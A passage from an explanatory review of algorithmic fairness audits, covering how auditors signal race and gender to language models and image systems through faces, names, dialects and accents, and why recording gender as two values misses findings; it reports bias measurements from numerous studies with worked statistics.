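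To count the Black people in a set of pictures, somebody has to decide what a Black person looks like. According to Khan and Fu, Benthall and Haynes argue that using racial categories to measure fairness can make those categories seem natural and reproduce the inequality behind them. Khan and Fu's results support this, since the classifiers agreed most about people who fit a narrow type. An auditor could therefore rate an image generator as diverse because its faces were stereotypical enough for the classifier to recognize.

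Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers can't ignore racial categories, because people are affected by the race that others believe them to be. This argument applies especially well to representation. If every generated picture of a chief executive looks like a white man, viewers get the message that chief executives are white men. Such an audit should measure perceived categories, and generated faces don't belong to real people whose identities it could misreport.

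The reply justifies asking how viewers see a face, but a single program's answer is weak evidence of how viewers see it. Auditors would do better to ask viewers from the places where the pictures will appear, and to report how much they disagree instead of keeping only the majority label. If 60% of viewers see a face as Latina and 40% as white, reporting only "Latina" would leave out a finding about the picture.

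The objection is stronger for photographs of real people, who have identities of their own and haven't agreed to the labels. The LAION annotations assign a guessed gender and race to millions of these people, and the classifier that produced the labels could be used on other photographs too. Girrbach and colleagues share the annotations and the classifier only on request, with researchers who accept their terms. That lowers the risk of misuse, but the people pictured still have no say in how they are labeled.

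## Language audits: groups from names, dialect and accent

A language model that processes a CV or answers a question usually receives no photo or profile field showing the person's demographic category. Auditors therefore signal the category in the text, most often with a name, and compare the answers.

### Arrest ads beside names

Auditors used names as cues well before chatbots existed. In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) used google.com and reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads, for the name searches mentioned in the first section. Many of the ads came from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records, and some showed the person's name followed by "Arrested?".

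Sweeney took most of the first names from studies of births in Massachusetts and California, then found real people online who had them. Where a photograph was available, it showed a Black person for 88% of the Black-identifying names and a white person for 96% of the white-identifying ones. Some names were weaker signals of race, and only about half of the pictured people called Jamal or Leroy appeared Black.

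On Reuters, 60% of the company's ads beside Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", compared with 48% beside white-identifying names. On Google's own site, nine in ten of its ads suggested a criminal record. The two groups of names differed more in the number of ads there than in their wording, with about 44 ads per 100 Black-identifying names and 5 per 100 white-identifying names. Comparing only the wording would have missed most of that difference.

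The study couldn't establish the cause because Sweeney could see only the ads. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same ad text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. Google's system may have learned from users' clicks which version to show. The searches used real people's names, so surnames varied along with first names. Some names also broke the pattern, such as Dustin, a white-identifying name that drew "arrest" ads 81% of the time on Reuters.

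### One application, two names

Auditors can run a cleaner test on language models because they write the whole input. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, adapted a field experiment on large American employers. For each of about 6,000 real job advertisements, they created four pairs of fictitious applicants. The two applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs.

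Most pairs contribute nothing to the gap, because both applicants get the same answer. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, the answers differed in 1,396 pairs (5.8%). In 953 of these, only the white-named applicant got a "yes", and in the other 443, only the Black-named applicant did.

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether so uneven a split could easily arise by chance:

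χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² ÷ (953 + 443) = 186

If names made no difference, a value above 3.84 would occur 5% of the time. If the 5.8% counts differences in both directions, it corresponds to the gross measure in housing tests. The difference of 2.1 points corresponds to the net measure.

The distinction matters because language models can give different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, to zero, but even this doesn't guarantee identical answers. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a clinical system that changed its decision in 8.7% of reruns of an identical prompt at ordinary settings. If an audit of that system found that changing the name altered 9% of decisions, the name might have had no effect. Random changes tend to cancel out in the net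 measure, but they inflate the gross one. Young and Matthews therefore recommend that auditors report how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun.

Auditors need many names per group to tell whether a difference comes from the group or from one name. A model may respond differently to "Tyrone" because of a famous Tyrone in its training data, and running the same two names thousands of times would only measure that effect more precisely.

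### Where the names come from

To choose the names, auditors need records that list names alongside race. The early lists came from birth records, which omit people born abroad, about 13% of the US population. *Demographic aspects of first names* points out this gap and uses mortgage applications instead. Rosenman, Olivella and Imai (2023), in *Race and ethnicity data for first, middle, and surnames*, used voter registers from six Southern states, where people state their own race. They published the racial make-up of 136,000 first names, along with surname data that can improve BISG. The categories are White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and "Other", and only 1.6% of the voters are Asian.

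Some of these names are very rare. The list includes any name that appears at least 25 times in 42 files, seven from each state. Someone who stayed registered throughout is counted seven times, so four such people are enough to put a name on the list. An auditor should therefore set a minimum frequency as well as a minimum racial share.

Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, counted a first name as white, Hispanic or Asian only if at least 90% of the people who had it belonged to that group. They accepted 80% for Black first names because fewer names are so distinctively Black. For surnames, they required 90% for white and Asian names, 80% for Hispanic names and 45% for Black names, so a surname could count as Black even if most people who had it weren't Black.

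A high threshold also doesn't make a name typical of the group. Even if nine in ten people with a certain name are Black, only one Black person in a thousand may have it. Fryer and Levitt, whose list Sweeney used, found that distinctively Black names emerged in California in the 1970s and linked the change to the Black Power movement. A test with names such as DeShawn and Lakisha shows how a model treats people with those names, but it may not show how the model treats a Black applicant called Emily.

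*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) started from the same voter data but narrowed the list of names with an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that related texts get similar numbers. Törnberg used it to measure how closely each name was associated with phrases such as "Black American community", then kept 20 male and 20 female names for each of five groups, all much closer to that group than to any other.

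This method probably finds names that language models associate strongly with a group, but the lists still contain some unexpected names. The voter data have no Arab category, so Törnberg picked Arab names from "Other". The resulting list includes Rajesh, a common Indian name, and Arlene. The list for Black women mixes Shaniqua and Tamika with Bessie, Hattie and Mable, which suggest someone much older. The "Asian" names are East Asian, so the results don't cover Indians or Filipinos.

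Names signal some groups much better than others. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) cites a test of software that guesses race from names. The software misclassified 55–75% of people who identified as Filipino, Black, or Middle Eastern and North African, but fewer than 10% of those who identified as white, Chinese or Korean. It would probably misclassify Teresa Santos, the half-Filipino woman from the first section. Many Chinese names no longer indicate gender when written in the Latin alphabet, and hardly any names signal disability or sexual orientation.

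Gautam and colleagues consider it unacceptable to infer a real person's identity from a name, but acceptable to study what a language model associates with names. A paired test with invented applicants avoids misclassifying anyone, as long as the auditor describes the result as the model's response to names.

### What else a name carries

A name that clearly signals race can also signal other things. Crabtree and colleagues asked 4,026 people in the United States to judge names from a list of 600. They thought people with Hispanic names were about 20 percentage points less likely to be US citizens than people with white names. They also expected people with Black or Hispanic names to have less education and lower incomes. Participants thought people with Asian surnames were more likely to be citizens if their first names were English.

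The attributes people infer from names vary by country. Gautam and colleagues note that Germans associate the name Kevin with a lower social class, and that South Indian names often indicate caste. A name such as Fatima may suggest a religion and a family history of migration as well as an ethnic group.

A single pair of names can't separate these signals. Suppose a model gives the following scores to otherwise identical applications (the numbers are invented).

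| | Name that suggests an educated family | Name that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| White name | 80 | 76 |
| Black name | 79 | 75 |

An auditor who compared the top-left name with the bottom-right one would report a racial gap of 5 points, although 4 of those points come from class and 1 from race. Listing the same degree on both CVs might not fix this, because a name can still suggest a family background that the CV doesn't mention.

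Matching names on perceived class also has a drawback, because it can understate the harm of discrimination. If an employer assumes that an applicant is poor because the applicant is Black, that assumption is part of the discrimination, and matching removes it from the test. Crabtree and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be right to study all the signals a name carries together. An auditor who does this measures the effect of the name and shouldn't attribute it to race alone.

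*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) avoided names for this reason and asked models to choose between equally qualified men and women. This removes class from the comparison but makes the purpose of the question much easier to guess. A Belgian survey, *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?*, instead advises researchers to test how people perceive the names and, in hiring tests, to add cues such as hobbies or languages. These cues make the group clearer, but a hobby also has associations unrelated to the group.

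Because of these cues, deleting the name may not hide an applicant's background. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) gave nine models 620 CVs that listed the same languages but had different cues in their prose. The models identified the intended ethnocultural group 76% of the time on average. They were always right when the cues were obvious, but their accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% when the cues were faint. When the models scored the CVs, the groups' scores hardly differed, so a model can recognize a group without treating it differently.

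### Why hiring tests disagree

Some hiring audits find that language models favour white men, and others find that they favour women or Black applicants. The model's age explains part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues ran the same race test on fourteen models and a similar gender test on thirteen. Positive numbers in the table are percentage-point gaps in favour of white or male names.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
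|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | −5.80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

None of the thirteen newer models significantly favoured white names. The largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.01 points, for Llama-3.1-8B. The field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in favour of white names.

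Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved towards neutrality. That is plausible, but they couldn't observe the training. They also tested only one model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, so its difference from the newer models is limited evidence about 2023 models in general.

The direction of bias can also depend on what the auditor asks. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) rated women as more qualified than men with identical CVs and were up to three times as likely to hire them, yet recommended paying them less. For some models, the recommended pay was around 89 cents for every dollar offered to a man. An audit of only hiring or only pay would have missed one of these opposing biases. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites a test by Rozado in which nearly all of 22 models preferred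 women across 70 professions. The paper suggests that contrary findings may come from the framing of the task and gendered language in job descriptions.

Törnberg found a similar split for race. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 and 7.6 percentage points respectively. But 18 of the 19 rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. The texts gave the models little else to judge (one described someone who enjoys quiet moments at home and likes routine), so a name could have more influence than it would on a full CV. Most of the gaps were small, and only 116 of the 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

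In a 2026 study of charitable aid by Lukk, models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the same reversal occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models and fixed their main test before collecting the data.

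The reversal didn't appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. In the hiring ratings, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity study. Being first on the list raised a candidate 0.11 places in the rankings, at least as much as any demographic effect.

When the four applications in a ranking differed only in the name, the models always returned a tie. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties aren't evidence of a hidden racial preference. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore drew their conclusions from rankings of applications that differed in quality, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at each quality level. They also planted artificial gaps to check that the method could detect bias. The method measured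 a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 but couldn't reliably detect gaps of 0.10 or less, so small biases may have gone undetected.

Forbidding ties can make a model appear biased. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between CVs, the ratio between groups' selection rates was 0.39, less than half the 0.8 threshold in the American four-fifths rule. When they allowed ties, most models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons. The forced-choice result is still relevant if an employer's software requires a choice, but it doesn't show how a model would behave when it can rate two people equally.

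Some audits also test search systems. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that CV search based on embeddings favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. Such a search ranks documents by their similarity to a job description instead of answering a question, so training a chatbot to give fair answers wouldn't necessarily change its rankings. The 85% figure doesn't show how large the advantage was in each comparison.

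### When the name belongs to the user

Hiring tests concern people whom someone else is judging, but a chatbot may also have its own user's name. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) calls fairness towards the user "first-person fairness" and notes that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's. ChatGPT can store a user's first name between conversations, so the name could influence unrelated answers. Users see only their own answers and can't notice a difference, but small differences could reinforce stereotypes across hundreds of millions of users.

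Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested three models with this kind of remembered name. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether an employer was breaking the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender. The researchers took 50 names per combination of race and gender from each of three lists. Black and white names led to nearly the same answers on average. The choice of list hardly mattered, although the lists shared few names.

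### Dialect as a cue

Dialect had a stronger effect on the same models. In a 2024 experiment, Hofmann and colleagues asked earlier models to describe the speaker of a sentence written in either Standard American English or African American English. The models produced more negative adjectives for the speaker of African American English, even though the meaning was the same.

Törnberg found that the problem persisted in models tested in early 2026. The table gives the average gaps across 19 models, in percentage points. The first column of numbers compares Black names with white names, and the second compares African American English with Standard American English.

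| Judgement | Name | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Hireable | +3.1 | −30.5 |
| Self-disciplined | −6.0 | −14.8 |
| Educated speaker | −2.0 | −68.8 |
| Professional tone | −0.9 | −77.4 |

An employer who tested these models only with names might conclude that they slightly favour Black applicants. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the easiest bias to test for, a lower hiring score for a Black name, but not the less visible one.

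The two columns aren't fully comparable, because changing the dialect alters the grammar throughout a text, while changing a name alters only the name. A model may call a text less professional because it is informal, whoever wrote it. Judgements of hireability and self-discipline are better evidence of bias against the speaker, though formality could affect them too. A comparison with equally informal writing in another dialect would help separate the effect of informality from bias against the speaker. Törnberg also wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features to standard sentences, so they may contain more of these features than ordinary speech does. Many Black Americans don't speak African American English, so the results describe how models treat people who use it.

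Outside the United States, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, studied Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan, which is spoken in Suriname. They gave seven models a mix of Straattaal and standard Dutch words, such as *doekoe* and *geld* (both "money"). For each word, the model had to choose between a name such as Mohamed and a name such as Martijn.

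The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every choice matched the stereotype. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87, meaning that about 94% of its choices matched the stereotype, while Qwen3-30B scored 0.05, close to chance. Dutch participants made the same association strongly in a similar test.

The association is partly accurate, because Straattaal developed among young people from migrant families. It doesn't show that a model would treat Straattaal speakers worse. A 2025 study of German dialects by Bui and colleagues, which Oldenhof and colleagues describe, provides stronger evidence. Models linked dialect speakers to traits such as being uneducated or careless, and these associations affected simulated hiring decisions.

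### Accent as a cue

Models that accept speech can respond to how a user sounds. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared six English accents in three such models. LFM2-Audio's answers scored 0.59 points higher for helpfulness when the speaker had a Southern British accent than when the accent was Eastern European. The largest gap for Qwen3-Omni was only 0.14. Comparisons of respectfulness were tied 88% of the time, so a check for rude answers would have missed the gaps in helpfulness. However, when a language model picked the best and worst answers from a set, no accent did significantly better or worse than mainstream American English.

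*VIBE* (2026) measured how far a model's answers shifted with the speaker's accent. In a check with 24 speakers, the average shift was 8.25 for advice and 1.97 for reviews of job candidates, so an audit limited to hiring would have found the smallest shift. Developers may have worked harder on hiring bias, or advice may leave more room for answers to vary. In *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), nine models were fairly insensitive to the speaker's gender but highly sensitive to the language and to the order of the answer options.

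A model's mishearing of words can confound accent tests but not name tests. A speaker who gets poor advice because the model misheard them is still worse off, but the remedy is better speech recognition. To check for mishearing, auditors can give the model a correct transcript and a description of the accent. If the gap in advice remains, mishearing can't be the cause.

### Hinting at a group and naming it

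Young and Matthews tested whether indirect cues reveal more bias than labels, as researchers often expect because developers train models to be careful when a prompt mentions race. They used two versions of six acute pain cases, one that stated the patient's race and sex and one in which only a name suggested them. They found no difference between patient groups that remained significant after correction in either version. A larger test of 17 models, in 24 configurations, also found none.

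The result is much firmer for pain ratings than for opioid decisions. The larger test ruled out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but the first study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The same white male patient received the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings.

For dialects, naming the group can increase the bias. Explicitly mentioning Straattaal, standard Dutch and migration background raised the models' stereotype scores by 0.36 on average, and Bui and colleagues found the same pattern for German dialects. This may be because developers have trained models to handle race carefully but have given less attention to regional and urban dialects. The label may also make the association clearer to a model that only partly recognizes the words.

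Tonneau and colleagues compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in one experiment. For each question, they measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then correlated these shifts, with 1 meaning that two cues moved the answers in the same pattern. Black names and explicit labels correlated at about 0.84, but African American English correlated with the other Black cues at only about 0.49. When the type of cue was the same, the shifts for Black and white users correlated at 0.98. The answers therefore depended more on how the researchers signalled a group than on which group it was. For legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues made the model look more favourable to Black users, while others made it look less favourable.

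*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) looked for a cause inside three small models by comparing direct statements of race in clinical notes with indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country of origin. Direct mentions of Black patients activated parts of the models linked to words such as "African" and "slavery", while indirect cues activated parts linked to "Haiti" and "Caribbean". For white patients, the indirect cues pointed to Russia. A note that a patient needs a Russian interpreter signals migration at least as much as race, so comparing it with the word "white" changes two attributes at once.

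Auditors should therefore choose both cues and categories that will occur when the system is used. For a CV-screening tool, the cue may be a name, but auditors should also test a chatbot or voice assistant with the dialects and accents of its users.

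## Gender recorded as two values

Most of the audits described so far sort people into women and men, whether they take gender from a profile, a face or a name. These sources don't all measure the same thing, and some people fit neither value.

### What "gender" can mean

"Gender" covers several things that usually coincide but don't have to. Sex refers to biological attributes such as chromosomes and genitals. Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that even sex doesn't divide neatly in two, because intersex people have bodies or chromosomes that fit neither category. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. A transgender person's gender identity differs from the sex on their birth record, while a cisgender person's matches it. Gender expression is how someone presents, for example through clothes and hair.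 Perceived gender is the gender that other people or a classifier assign to someone.

In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2020) distinguish several kinds of gender in language. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes, while lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs". Referential gender is expressed when a writer refers to a particular person as "he", "she" or "they", or with a neopronoun such as "xe" or "ze". None of these reliably indicates a person's gender identity. Some drag performers, for instance, go by "she" on stage and "he" off it.

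| Audit measure | What it captures | A common error |
|---|---|---|
| Profile field | The option a user picked, which may mean sex or identity | The list may lack the user's own answer |
| First name | The usual gender of people with that name in some set of records | The same name can belong to men in one country and women in another |
| Pronoun | How a writer refers to someone | A woman and a non-binary person may both use "she" |
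| Face | Perceived gender, based largely on expression | Nobody can see an identity |
| Voice | Perceived gender, based largely on pitch | Pitch depends on anatomy and habit |

Names are a weak measure of gender even for people who fit one of the two values. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) gives the example of Andrea, a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English, German and Spanish. Many Turkish first names are unisex.

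Voice is also an unreliable guide to gender. Testosterone during puberty tends to lengthen and thicken the vocal cords, which lowers the voice. According to Sanchez and colleagues, this happens to most cisgender men, many trans men, some trans women and many non-binary people. A program that sorts speakers by pitch therefore detects something closer to hormonal history than to gender.

### How often researchers use two values

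Three reviews have counted binary treatment, each in a different field.

| Review | Papers counted | Share using two values |
|---|---|---|
| Urman and colleagues | 38 platform audits of gender, to 2024 | 84% |
| Cao and Daumé | 84 papers on language technology that deal with social gender | 93% |
| Sanchez and colleagues | 107 papers on speech and gender or sex, 2013–2023 | 86% |

Urman and colleagues found that 32 of the 38 audits treated gender as binary, and they describe five of the other six. Leidinger and Rogers, who studied search autocompletion, included transgender identities. Ovalle and colleagues tested text generation with identities such as genderqueer and genderfluid, and another audit covered a range of non-cisgender identities. *Perceptions in Pixels* and a study by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues of how social media platforms infer gender each added one umbrella category,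 "non-binary".

Cao and Daumé started from a random sample of about 150 papers that mention "gender". Almost all the papers on social gender also assumed that a person's gender never changes, for example by applying a person's current label to years of old posts. Only 2 of 56 papers on English considered neopronouns or "they" for a specific person. Two of Daumé's own papers were among those that assumed gender is binary.

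Sanchez and colleagues report that 79 of the 107 speech papers never defined gender and 86 didn't separate it from sex. Definitions became somewhat more common from 2023. Stańczak and Augenstein, who surveyed 304 papers on gender bias in language technology, list treating gender as binary first among the field's four main limitations.

These counts stop at the end of 2024, but some later audits also recorded gender as two values. Balestrio's 2026 audit of image generators used a classifier with two gender labels, and the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues compared male names with female ones.

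### Why two values persist

Auditors often take their gender categories from a platform. Facebook has offered users 58 gender options since 2014, but the delivery reports that Ali and colleagues used still divided nearly everyone into men and women. Sanchez and colleagues note that Prolific, a site that recruits paid participants, also makes people choose male or female according to their official documents, although several countries, including Germany and India, issue documents with a third marker. Prolific now lets people add their gender identity and whether they are trans.

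Researchers also inherit categories from old datasets. Several standard speech collections have only male and female labels, so researchers who reuse them can't study anyone else. Common Voice, a public collection of donated recordings, has since added options. Its English edition let speakers choose only female or male in 2021, but by early 2024 it also offered "transgender", "non-binary" and "don't wish to say".

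The small number of non-binary people also discourages auditors from using a third category. If 1% of a platform's users are non-binary, an auditor needs a random sample of 38,500 people to get 385 non-binary users, enough to measure a share to within about 5 percentage points. Auditors therefore tend to drop small third categories during analysis, as Guilbeault and colleagues did with the 2% of "non-binary" judgements in their image audit.

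The usual statistics also suit two groups. A scale from all women to all men can't represent a third gender, and a paired test compares two versions of an input. Adding gender values increases the number of versions to test. An audit that varies the gender of both people in a dispute needs four versions of each story with two values and nine with three.

Most occupation audits use official statistics as their benchmark. In the United States, these statistics have long recorded gender as two values, and federal policy now makes a third unlikely. Executive Order 14168, which President Trump signed on 20 January 2025, defines sex as an unchangeable classification as male or female. It requires federal agencies to offer only those two options on forms that collect a person's sex, and bars them from requesting gender identity. While the order stands, auditors can't expect new federal figures on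 how many nurses or engineers are non-binary. They can still count non-binary people in a system's output, but they will need another benchmark.

### What audits find beyond two values

Cao and Daumé tested coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. A search engine that fails at this task, for example by not connecting "xyr" to the person it refers to, may miss pages about that person. Cao and Daumé collected 95 documents, including fan fiction and Wikipedia articles about non-binary people. More than half the pronouns in these documents were "they" or neopronouns.

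Five systems did poorly, with the best reaching an F1 score of 34%. (F1 combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are right, with recall, the share of the right answers that it finds.) One of the five had scored 60% on a standard test. The systems did poorly partly because they often failed to detect the pronouns. They found at least 95% of the uses of "he" and "she", about 90% of "they" and about 13% of neopronouns. Two systems found no neopronouns.

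Those systems predate today's chatbots, but early large language models had a similar weakness. In 2023 Ovalle and colleagues found that models misgendered people more often when the prompt used singular "they" or a neopronoun than when it used "he" or "she".

*How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested four commercial face analysis services on photographs with hashtags that stated the person's gender. The services correctly classified 98% of the people tagged simply as women or men, but only about 70% of the trans men. They misclassified every agender, genderqueer and non-binary person because they had no label for them. Adding a label and more training photographs wouldn't fix this, because a face doesn't show whether someone is non-binary.

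*Stereotypes and Smut* (Ungless, Ross and Lauscher, 2023) compared the pictures three image generators produced from prompts naming cisgender and non-cisgender identities. The generators depicted some non-cisgender identities as less human, more stereotyped and more sexualised. An audit that counts women and men would assign most of these figures to one of the two categories and miss these differences.

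Moderation software can also mistake the way people talk within a community for abuse. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, studied slurs that LGBTQ people have reclaimed. They took 109 posts by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles and swapped in eight terms. Six transgender or non-binary annotators judged whether each version was harmful. They considered 15.5% of the versions harmful if the author belonged to the group the word refers to, and 82.4% if the author didn't.

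The software rarely made this distinction. In posts by members of the group, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful ones, but only 18% of the posts it flagged were harmful, barely more than the 15.5% it would have got by flagging every post. Telling the models who the author was and giving them worked examples raised the best F1 score to 0.53. When the wording showed that the author belonged to the group, no model scored above 0.24.

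These figures probably overstate the error rate for ordinary posts, because Dorn and colleagues chose posts that one of the tested classifiers had already rated highly toxic. The lowest scores also rest on few cases. Judging from the published recall figures, only about 15 of the 464 posts with clear signs of group membership were harmful. Still, the annotators' judgements changed greatly with the author's identity, and a moderation auditor who compared only men's and women's posts would have no reason to test for that.

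### Why "non-binary" is too broad

Adding a third value helps, but it can hide differences just as two values do. In Cao and Daumé's documents, 35% of the pronouns were "they" and 18% were neopronouns. An audit that merged them into "non-binary pronouns" would report that the systems found about 64%:

(35 × 90% + 18 × 13%) ÷ 53 ≈ 64%

"They" worked nearly as well as "he" and "she", while neopronouns hardly worked at all, so that figure is misleading if read as a moderate problem for everyone in the group.

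A person can also belong to more than one of these categories. Four of Dorn and colleagues' six annotators described their own gender, using 2.25 terms each on average. Three chose "non-binary", two "transgender" and two "feminine", while "agender", "trans femme" and "gender fluid" were each chosen once. A form that accepts only one answer would have discarded more than half of these terms.

A list such as "female, male, transgender, non-binary" is also flawed because it combines two questions. A trans woman can truthfully choose either "female" or "transgender", and if she chooses "transgender", the audit does not count her as a woman. For this reason, Sanchez and colleagues criticise a speech study that described its participants as "34 male, 35 female, 17 transgender". It is better to ask about gender and about being trans separately, and to allow several answers to the gender question.

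Western terms also leave people out. Cao and Daumé tried to include identities such as *hijra* in South Asia, *muxe* in Oaxaca and *fa'afafine* in Samoa. Each has its own history and social position, so an auditor who labels all three "non-binary" will learn little about how a system treats any of them.

### Animal stories with hardly any female characters

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue a story about a talking animal whose gender the prompt didn't mention. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, and it went to a farm, kitchen, river or store. The researchers collected 23,800 stories and sorted them into four categories by the animal's pronouns: masculine, feminine, neutral ("it" or "they") and no pronoun. The table combines the last two, and its final column shows what an audit with only two values would have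 reported.

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

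Recording gender as two values is enough to show a strong male default. Across all the models, 95% of the animals with a gender were male. But the two-value figure is misleading for OLMo3, which looks almost as balanced as people even though it wrote female animals only about a quarter as often as people did.

The people in the last row, 1,327 readers of the online magazine *The Pudding*, completed only the river story, so the fairest comparison is with the models' river stories, in which 31.6% of the animals were masculine and 2.8% feminine. The models used masculine pronouns about a fifth less often than people did and feminine ones about four-fifths less often, with gender-neutral wording replacing female characters far more than male ones.

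In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that AI companies use neutral language to avoid gender bias when a character's gender is ambiguous. This explanation fits the results, but so does the English habit of calling an animal "it", and outsiders can't see how the companies trained their models. The neutral stories also did little for non-binary representation. Finkley and colleagues found only two that used "they" for a single character, and one of those characters was a human in a minor role.

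### Blaming men and women for the same behaviour

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how ten chatbots respond to men and women, using 1,298 scenarios in which someone behaves badly and then asks for advice. The researchers wrote each scenario without stating gender, then made two versions, beginning "I am a man" and "I am a woman". A separate AI model rated the replies.

In conflicts between partners, the chatbots put the full blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women, and showed women more empathy. GPT-5.4 fully blamed men in 90.2% of cases and women in 67.9%. In public disputes, such as taking credit for a colleague's work, the gap in full blame was about 6 points. With a different rating model, the differences went in the same direction in 97.5% of the comparisons, and human readers mostly agreed with the ratings.

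The larger gap is harder to interpret because every couple was a man and a woman, so changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changed the injured partner from a woman to a man. The chatbots could have been harsher on men, more protective of women or both. The public scenarios don't have this problem because the other person's gender is never stated. But subtracting 6 from 23 wouldn't isolate the effect of the partner's gender, because the two sets describe different kinds of conflict.

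Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, separated the two explanations. They took 11,270 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with all four combinations of narrator and opponent gender. Four models then judged whether the narrator was at fault. Making the narrator female reduced the odds of blame by 9% to 52%, depending on the model, while making the opponent female multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2. The opponent's gender therefore affected the models' judgments more than the narrator's did.

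Verdicts changed less than those multipliers suggest. With GPT-5 mini, which had the 9.2 multiplier, changing one person's gender altered 10.7% of verdicts. The changes favouring women exceeded those against them by 4.8 percentage points. Some of the changes were random, since the models didn't always give the same verdict when rerun on the same case.

Swapping one partner's gender also turns a mixed-sex couple into a same-sex one, so the models might have been responding to sexual orientation. Sharma and colleagues checked this with 6,855 non-romantic disputes. The effect of a female opponent remained significant in all four models, and the effect of a female narrator remained significant in three.

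The size of the bias varies with the test. *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which men received only 0.16 points more fault on a scale from 0 to 7. The newsletter also mentions a 2024 study of romantic conflicts that used more than two gender categories. The models in that study favoured women most, then people with gender-neutral names, then men.

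### When two values are defensible

Si and colleagues defend their binary design as a way to isolate the effect of the narrator's gender, and Sharma and colleagues say the effect they studied is defined by a contrast between women and men. Both arguments hold for the claims these studies make. If a chatbot excuses a woman for something it condemns in a man, that is unequal treatment, whatever the results for non-binary people. But a study that compares only women and men shouldn't be described as a complete audit of gender bias.

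Using two gender values is also reasonable when the records contain only two. An employer whose files list only "F" or "M" can still discover that it promotes women less often than men, and guessing which employees are non-binary would add errors without helping anyone. Even an employer that has this information may have good reason not to publish separate results for non-binary employees, because if there are only three, the results could reveal who they are.

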